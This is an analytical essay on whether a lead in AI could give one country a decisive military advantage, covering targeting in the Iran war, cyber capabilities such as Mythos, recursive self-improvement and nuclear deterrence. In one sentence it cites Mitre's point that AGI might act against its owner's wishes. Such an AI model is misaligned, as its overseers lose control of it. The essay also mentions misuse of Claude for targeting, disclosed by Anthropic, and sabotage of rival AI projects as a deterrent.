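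Submarines spread much faster than electricity. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. Ding and Dafoe say electricity was slower because it was a general-purpose technology, which needed new skills and equipment in every branch of the armed forces. They add that general-purpose technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry in them. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it lacked the electrical industry to build on this. Horowitz had suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If Ding and Dafoe are right, AI could instead widen the gap between countries with an AI industry and those without one, but the United States and China both have one.

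AI is software, so it may spread faster than radio did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, built by the software company Palantir. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 a year later. Even so, Project Maven was almost nine years old when the United States first used the platform in a large war.

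Once forces have AI, they still need good data and a clear idea of what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, treat machine learning as a way to make prediction cheap. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. By judgment they mean deciding what is worth doing. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and when predictions get cheaper, the data and judgment that go with them become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work accordingly:

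| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Machines make costly errors: targeting |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

They argue that most of war lacks reliable data, requires many hard judgments, or both. An enemy can also change the problem once AI has become good at solving it. They therefore expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers in China's armed forces also complain of scarce data, and of commanders who know little about AI.

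Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguished prediction from judgment before chatbots and AI agents became widespread. Today's models can draft plans and weigh options in addition to classifying images, which makes that distinction less clear. But even if a model plans very well, someone still has to decide what the war is for, and the model cannot supply facts that nobody has collected.

### How long a lead lasts in the field

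A model has no military effect until units use it. Suppose the leading country develops a new model, and its rival develops an equally good one some months later. Both armed forces then need time to approve the model, install it and train people. The period in which only the leader's forces have AI that good is:

window = model lead + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

If the leader is three months ahead but takes 12 months to field a model, and its rival takes nine, the window is 3 + 9 − 12, or zero months. Both armies then start using AI of that quality in the same month.

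| Model lead | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 9 months | 0 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | −3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months |

A negative window means the rival's soldiers get the better AI first, even though the rival's companies developed it later. Approving a model a month sooner adds as much to the window as extending the model lead by a month. Faster approval could be the easier way to gain an advantage, since America's lead is only three to eight months by most measurements.

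The US has been slow to approve models for classified work. Graylin writes that certification can take over a year. He also cites unnamed reports that planners of the Iran operations used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then 20 months old. If he is right, and America's model lead was six months, Chinese forces would have had AI at least as good provided they could field a model within 14 months of its release. A model's age isn't quite the same as its fielding time, since a unit may adopt a model promptly and then keep it for a year, but age is what matters when comparing two armies at a given moment.

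According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that these protected systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". The two accounts may describe different stages, with the long delay coming before a network is ready for a new supplier.

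Politics can also lengthen the delay. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 it refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models within six months. The Pentagon has since made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that Grok, a rival model from xAI, also played a part in the strikes on Iran. A country with several good suppliers can withstand such a dispute, but its forces still lose time switching between them.

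Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that some American officials believed in March that the country was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for national defence, and that Anthropic was a big reason. If the model lead was about six months, their estimate implies that America fields models at least as fast as China does. Graylin, by contrast, believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. The officials wanted to keep Anthropic's models and Graylin wants a less confrontational policy, so each had a reason to favour their own conclusion. Neither provides measurements of how long Chinese units take to field models.

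### What happened in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukraine is the best evidence that quick adoption matters. *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, Jensen's testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, describes how civilian engineers, non-profit groups and soldiers built Delta, a battlefield software platform, and kept improving it during the war. Jensen concluded that the side that updates its models faster will gain the advantage. Ukraine had no lead in frontier models, which supports the view that use matters more than invention. Delta's effect on the course of the war is harder to isolate, because Ukraine also received foreign weapons and intelligence and both sides kept adapting.

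Israel used AI to help choose targets in Gaza, against an enemy with no air force, and the fighting still lasted two years, until the ceasefire of October 2025. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that people immediately drew parallels with Gaza when they learned that American forces were using Claude in Iran. RUSI considers AI-assisted targeting itself fairly ordinary by now, but its scale and speed in Iran seemed new.

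The Iran campaign began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the Maven platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. It put data from many sources on one map, marked possible targets, suggested which aircraft or missile to use and let the operator order the strike. Officers had previously needed eight or nine separate systems to do this. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, so this comparison may overstate the reduction in staff, but even a much smaller reduction would be large.

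The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, including over 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The total averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. Choosing targets quickly helps most when there is a long list of them, and an air force also needs enough bombs and aircraft to strike them.

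*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reports that the American commander in the region told Washington that Iran's known targets "had been mostly exhausted" by July. The first strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

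This is strong evidence that fast targeting is not enough to win a war, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Without Maven, the United States might have lost more aircraft or done less damage, and bombing alone may never have been able to achieve American aims in Iran. The war also did not test the effect of a narrow lead in AI, because the United States was far stronger than Iran in almost every other way. Destroying 1,000 targets on the first day could matter much more against a more equal opponent.

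AI seems to help most when the goal is clear and limited. CSIS cites reports that American forces used Claude through a Palantir system in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The operation achieved its immediate aim, but the reports don't show how much Claude contributed.

Speed can multiply errors as well. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) puts it at 175 or more. News reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If those reports are right, this is the error that Goldfarb and Lindsay's table predicts when the goal is clear but the data are poor. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government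 on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such mistakes. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

The weaker side had access to AI too. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that someone linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces. The attempt became public because Anthropic disclosed it. No company monitors the use of a downloaded open-weight model in this way.

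### Mythos and the length of a cyber lead

A better model should matter soonest in cyber operations, since attackers and defenders can use new software without building new weapons. At present a defender has to protect everything, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw. The RAND team assumes that AI will learn to write code with far fewer flaws, and reasons that this would help defenders most. That may well be right in the long run, but governments and companies will be running old code for years, and attackers can use AI to search it for flaws in the meantime. The team also warns that an enemy who took control of a network's AI security system could gain control of the whole network.

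Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a model lead with military value. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic limited its early release to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws in practice.

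Anthropic was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over its competitors was shorter. Graylin points to cybersecurity benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos. According to the House committees, Z.ai took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. America's lead over China in this ability therefore lasted about five months, or less if Chinese companies had equally good models they had not released.

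The window would be those five months if both governments could put such a model to use equally fast. If American agencies had to wait a year for certification while Chinese hackers used the open-weight model on its release day, the window would be 5 + 0 − 12, or minus seven months, meaning the Chinese hackers would have a seven-month head start. Nobody outside the agencies knows how long they take to put a model to use, and they may have quicker routes for cyber work than for targeting systems. Graylin adds that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to Mythos, in which case even a model its developer withholds may not stay exclusive.

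A short lead in cyber capabilities can still have lasting effects. A country with a five-month lead can use it to repair its most important systems and remain safer after its rival catches up. It can also use the lead to break into the rival's networks, and may keep that access until someone discovers it.

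## When an advantage would be decisive

A five-month lead in hacking is useful, but it would not let one great power rule the others. The third premise requires a much larger lead, usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced and defined in 2014. An actor has this advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition quoted in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND (Sytsma 2026).

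Most military advantages fall far short of being decisive. An edge improves a country's chances in a war it might still lose. Superiority in one domain, such as submarines, leaves rivals free to respond in another. If a country has a temporary monopoly on a weapon, its rivals only need to hold out until they have it too. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity for dominance from the intention to use it, since a country might be able to subdue its rivals but choose not to.

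### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by flying food and coal into the city.

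The bomb did not bring dominance, for several reasons. America had few bombs for most of the period and had to deliver them with slow aircraft. Soviet armies in central Europe could have responded to an atomic attack by marching west. American leaders had little desire to fight another world war, and Soviet spies in the bomb project helped the Soviet Union get its own bomb sooner.

America's four-year nuclear monopoly is a hard case for anyone who expects a lead in AI to be decisive, because few weapons have been so far ahead of what rivals had. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would reliably win everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. But those countries could usually expect that nuclear weapons would not be used against them. A more ruthless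 government with thousands of bombs might have gained much more from a four-year monopoly. AI might also help the leading country invent its next weapon, which the bomb did not do for America.

### A century of progress in a decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner built the argument of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* on that possibility. He expects AI companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. Its owner could run billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night. They would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, as if an army had gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Robots would build the new weapons in enormous numbers. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then be as decisive as America's lead in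 military technology over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years.

The arithmetic is simple:

gap in technology = speed of progress × lead

Speed here means how many ordinary years of military progress the leader makes in one calendar year. A leader that makes a century of progress in a decade has a speed of 10.

| Lead | Gap at speed 2 | Gap at speed 10 | Gap at speed 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
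| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 30 years | 150 years |

At a speed of 10, a lead of two or three years produces a gap of 20 to 30 years. A one-year lead, the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range, produces a gap of only 10 years, and would reach 20 only if a century of progress took five years or less. At a speed of 10, America's measured lead of three to eight months would produce a gap of two and a half to seven years. A six-month lead would match the gap of 1991 only if a century of progress took about two years.

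Aschenbrenner separately argues that even a short lead could be decisive. If AI improves very rapidly, a few months could separate systems about as capable as people from far stronger ones, and he thinks the stronger ones might disable a military with older technology by hacking alone. This depends on the hacking working almost perfectly, because there would be little time to build anything else.

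The table also measures the gap in designs, but wars depend on the weapons that units have. If the leader needs three years to build and issue a new generation of weapons, its rival has that long to steal the designs, prepare defences or threaten war. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on robot factories to shorten this delay.

### What the Gulf War shows

By Aschenbrenner's figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks, or nearly 100 for each coalition tank lost. The ground war lasted 100 hours and followed more than five weeks of bombing.

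The military analyst Stephen Biddle concluded in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology explains only part of these lopsided losses. American Marines who attacked in tanks designed around 1960 also suffered few losses. Many Iraqi units had dug their tanks in badly and posted too few lookouts. He argues that skill and technology interacted, because modern sights and guns let a well-trained army punish those mistakes with unusual severity. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided their worst errors, even though the Americans kept all their equipment.

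If Biddle is right, we cannot infer from the Gulf War what a 20-year lead would achieve against a competent opponent. Weisiger likewise expects advanced AI to widen the gap most against armies unprepared for modern battle, and less against other advanced armies.

The country behind in AI would still have capable models, and an army could learn to dig in its tanks even from a model several years behind. This weakens one possible defense of the analogy, that AI will supply skill as well as weapons, so a lead in weapons would bring a lead in skill.

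The war also left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. This was not a failure, because the coalition had set out only to free Kuwait, but it makes the war an example of overwhelming battlefield superiority rather than of one state's control over another. America overthrew him in 2003 but could not impose the government it wanted, and Weisiger points out that this was not for lack of military power.

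### How a short lead could grow

America's lead is shorter than the one Aschenbrenner assumed, so his conclusion now depends more heavily on recursive self-improvement. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses that term only for AI research that needs no human intervention. Companies are at an earlier stage, in which AI does a growing share of the work while people set priorities and judge results.

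Whether this process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI takes a year to become twice as good at research. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the improved AI finishes the next one in nine months and the one after that in less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI is still improving itself.

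Experiments and chips can also hold it back, just as the jobs that AI cannot do would limit a whole economy. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the speed-up would be only fivefold. The remaining 20 percent could be people checking results or chips running experiments. If chips are the limit, America's larger stock of compute becomes more valuable, but its progress is less likely to explode. Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies don't settle whether chips are the limit.

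Acceleration alone would not give the leader a permanent advantage, because a follower that went through the same acceleration six months later would close the gap once progress levelled off. The leader would have to win while the gap was large, or keep its discoveries from spreading.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that a country advancing fast enough would stay ahead despite leaks, because spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at human speed. If research went ten times faster than it does today, a secret that took six months to leak would be out of date by five years of progress at today's pace.

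That reply works for ideas but not for the theft of a finished model. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal an automated researcher, start its own intelligence explosion, and then might overtake America by taking fewer precautions. His argument therefore depends on American companies having far better security than he thought they had in 2024.

### A model of runaway leads

Sytsma turned this dispute into a simulation of two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. If the other influences are set aside, the gap in quality changes like this:

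gap after t years = starting gap × e^(λt)

When copying is stronger than self-improvement, λ is negative and the gap shrinks. Sytsma tried values from −0.30, which halves the gap every 2.3 years, to 0.50, which doubles it every 1.4 years. For the top value, he assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite copying. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give a λ of about 0.1.

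He ran the simulation 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and other values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The economies converge | about 21% |
| The gap grows, but stays below a hundredfold | about 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | about 51% |

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the model's assumptions. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs began with a self-reinforcing gap, and the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. The runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, and 96 percent of them had self-reinforcing AI progress. In the runs where the gap grew more slowly, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average, which is a smaller lead than America's economy already has over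 China's.

The simulation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 percent of runs, and a 24-month head start in 62 percent. A head start eight times as long therefore made only a moderate difference. If Sytsma's model is roughly right, whether America's lead compounds matters more than whether it is three months or eight.

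In about 4 percent of the hundredfold cases, the leader became dominant without AI progress reinforcing itself. Nearly all of these came from a cycle in which higher income paid for more hardware, which allowed wider use of AI and raised income again. These cases took longer to develop, which gave the follower more time to react.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed account of this from inside a company. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, and that a typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they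 could without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat high too.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The test is a small exercise, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, but *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes it as Claude running its own code 52 times faster.

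Claude has also done well on at least one other open problem, how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

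Judgment is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

Tests by outsiders point to the same weakness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report on an Epoch AI experiment in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had just devised. The human technique, which the models had never seen, lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar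 test, in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

These failures do not rule out a large speed-up, because most AI research is not invention. Anthropic argues that progress comes mainly from making something bigger, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a similar case at OpenAI, where the larger model carried out the later stages of the smaller one's training from a fairly vague instruction.

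The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a research group that assessed Anthropic in November. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It attributes most of the acceleration to AI and has so far seen no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns. METR researchers also report that the relevant skills are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

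AI is therefore already speeding up its own development, sooner than many sceptics expected. But a doubling is well short of the tenfold speed in Aschenbrenner's century-in-a-decade scenario, and his figure is for weapons, which people have to build and test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the test with the unpublished papers, also suggests that compute or data from real-world experiments could become a bottleneck once AI is better at research.

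### Wonder weapons and slower shifts

Jim Mitre of RAND described a more sudden route to dominance in his March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The first problem he lists is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, might produce a "wonder weapon". His example is a cyberattack so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the victim cannot strike back with a cyberattack of its own. He asks what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent in the field.

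Even that weapon would not necessarily be decisive in Bostrom's sense. The victim in Mitre's scenario could no longer retaliate by cyberattack, but might still have missiles, submarines and an army. Weisiger adds that a hacker, however clever, has no reliable way into a computer that is not connected to any outside network. He also notes that Russia has had every reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. But Russia's hackers are human, so this is only indirect evidence about what a far better attacker could do.

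Weisiger has a more general argument against wonder weapons. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes guess wrong. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with its army surrounded. A more intelligent planner might have identified it as the best gamble but could not have made it safe. Enemies also adapt, as both sides did in Ukraine when they answered drones with jamming and nets. This is a strong objection to the idea that better decisions alone will win wars, but it is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects entirely new weapons in quantities no rival could match.

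Mitre's next problem is a systemic shift, in which AGI gradually changes the competitions that Burdette's team studied, such as hiding versus finding. Like Horowitz, he argues that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. The remaining three problems concern other dangers but also affect whether a lead can be decisive. AGI might help people without expertise make dangerous weapons, which would spread power instead of concentrating it. AGI might also act against its owner's wishes, and then the leading country would not really hold the advantage.

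Finally, the race itself could cause instability if governments believe that the winner will take everything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, see an all-out race based on that belief as a serious risk to American security. Their point holds even if the belief is false, because governments act on what they expect their rivals to gain.

### Graylin's objections

Graylin thinks decisive strategic advantage may be an illusion. He argues that AI development has no end point, so no single threshold gives unlimited power to whoever crosses it first. Rivals copy quickly, and even America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. AI is also becoming a cheap commodity. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price, and in 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed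 nearly every month. He adds that the most vocal believers in decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money.

The premise could hold even without a finish line, because a lead in a continuous process can still grow, as it does in Sytsma's model whenever λ is positive. Whether the lead is decisive depends on how far apart the rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports Graylin here, arguing that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems, but not one whose AI is slightly behind. A short lead would then be decisive only if a few months of progress made an enormous difference.

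Graylin's best objection is fast copying, because Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. The main reply is that two countries with equally good models can still be unequal. Sytsma argues in an article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* that efficient models like DeepSeek's can close the gap in capability but not in infrastructure. America could still run more automated scientists because it would have more chips. The copying so far also happened while human researchers did most of the work and companies sold their best models to the public. A company that kept an automated researcher for its own use would be harder to copy.

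*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the cost of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. This makes it hard for any country to keep last year's level of AI to itself. But the decisive system, if there is one, would be the newest, and its owner might refuse to sell it. Lower running costs would also let the leader run more copies of it.

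Graylin also argues that the leader would have to use its advantage at once, in an untested all-out strike, or lose it within weeks or months. He may be overlooking slower kinds of pressure, such as threats or control of essential supplies. But a country with a short lead still has to choose between acting early with systems it barely understands and waiting until its rival has caught up.

### What has to hold at the same time

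For a lead in AI to become decisive, all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. AI speeds up research enormously, and the gains extend beyond software to weapons and manufacturing.
2. The leader moves faster than its rivals can copy, steal or independently invent what it has.
3. It can test, build and deploy the results before the rivals catch up.
4. The results overcome every important means of resistance, including nuclear retaliation, and no rival sabotages the project first.
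5. The leader keeps control of its AI and is willing to use the advantage, or can make others believe that it is.

AI research has sped up about twofold so far, which is partial evidence for the first condition. The measured lead is evidence against the second, although self-improving AI could change that. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation as a requirement for any decisive military advantage.

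The third and fourth conditions are difficult to meet together. A cyberattack needs no factories, so the leader could launch one during a short lead, but it is unlikely to disable every missile and submarine. Vast numbers of drones, sensors and interceptors might do more against a nuclear force, but a country would need years to build them, and its rivals would probably notice. Robots that could build such an arsenal within months would make it easier to meet both conditions, so progress in robotics and manufacturing may be a better indicator of how likely a decisive advantage is than AI benchmark scores.

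## How a rival could respond to a growing lead

A country that falls behind in AI can act before the leader has won. If it has nuclear weapons, it can threaten to use them. It can also sabotage the leader's AI projects, speed up its own, or bargain for limits on both sides. Its choice depends partly on how much it thinks the leader stands to gain.

### What AI would have to do to nuclear forces

States protect their second-strike capability, the power to retaliate after a nuclear attack, in different ways. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move some of theirs around on large trucks, and Britain relies entirely on submarines.

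Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 how AI might threaten nuclear forces. They argue that nuclear weapons limit what a stronger country can demand. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot make Russia give way on anything Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still struggle to coerce it. So even the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulation might not let a country dominate a rival with a working deterrent.

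To remove that limit, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survived. Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could make this possible. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into enemy territory and disable nuclear forces. He adds that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

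Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images that might show a submarine's wake. But watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, some in waters the rival patrols. The rival could jam the drones or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War, because they were loud and had to pass through narrow waters, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

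AI has better prospects against mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and China's military parades provide pictures of its launchers to train on. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would need to search and bombard. But the defender can respond cheaply, and without good AI, by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks and making the real ones drive faster.

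Missile defence would have less than 30 minutes to track warheads flying at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them from decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani find the danger of a cyberattack on command networks the hardest to assess. The attacker could not test its software on the real network without appearing to start a war. Cutting off a country's leaders also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone.

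The attacker also has to succeed everywhere at once. If it must destroy n weapons and has a chance q of destroying each, then:

chance of destroying them all = q^n

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, that chance rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, a sensor that exposes one launcher may expose most of them, which makes both total success and disastrous failure more likely.

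Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics argue that destroying 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate America. The other view, which has long guided American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that is right, AI could strengthen American threats even without making a perfect strike possible.

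### Whether computing power can overcome these obstacles

Like Burdette's team, Edward Geist of RAND doubts that any computer could clear the fog of war, partly because combining data from many sensors is such a hard computing problem. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, gives a second reason, which is that sensor data may be faulty or planted, and a computer cannot determine from the data alone which of them to ignore.

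An approximate answer to the computing problem would often be good enough on a battlefield, but it is much less useful for a first strike, because one overlooked submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Geist also agrees that AI can help the side that is hiding. He calls AI systems used for deception "fog-of-war machines", a term Karadeniz (2025) explains in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Lin points out that a defender can test such tricks against its own forces, which it understands much better than an attacker does.

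In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in more detail than Aschenbrenner that deterrence could fail. He argues that a disarming strike has been unaffordable, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leader could then afford large constellations of radar satellites to look for submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending contest. If interceptors cost $100,000, the side building interceptors would win.

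A tenfold saving would not be enough in that example, since it would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Pimpale's figures also suggest that a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production, which includes welding and assembly as well as office work.

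How well a rival could cope depends largely on whether it can adapt as fast as AI advances. If the leading country filled orbit with interceptors, rivals would see it and have years to respond. They might not notice if its software became much better at interpreting images it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks this could suddenly leave them vulnerable for a time. But to exploit that vulnerability, the leading country's president would have to risk the country on an untested claim that the software had found every weapon.

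An American search for China's nuclear weapons could make war more likely by frightening China into taking greater risks, even if the search never gave America the ability to disarm it. A government that fears for its deterrent may build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or prepare to fire as soon as it detects an attack. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

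### Sabotage and preventive attack

Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's survival is at stake. They are less believable as a response to a rival training a better model, so a country that is behind may want to make a smaller threat.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a response they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises their fear that superintelligence could give a great power the chance to carry out a disarming strike. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter every state from trying. Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* lists cyberattacks,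 insiders and disruption of data centres as possible means of sabotage.

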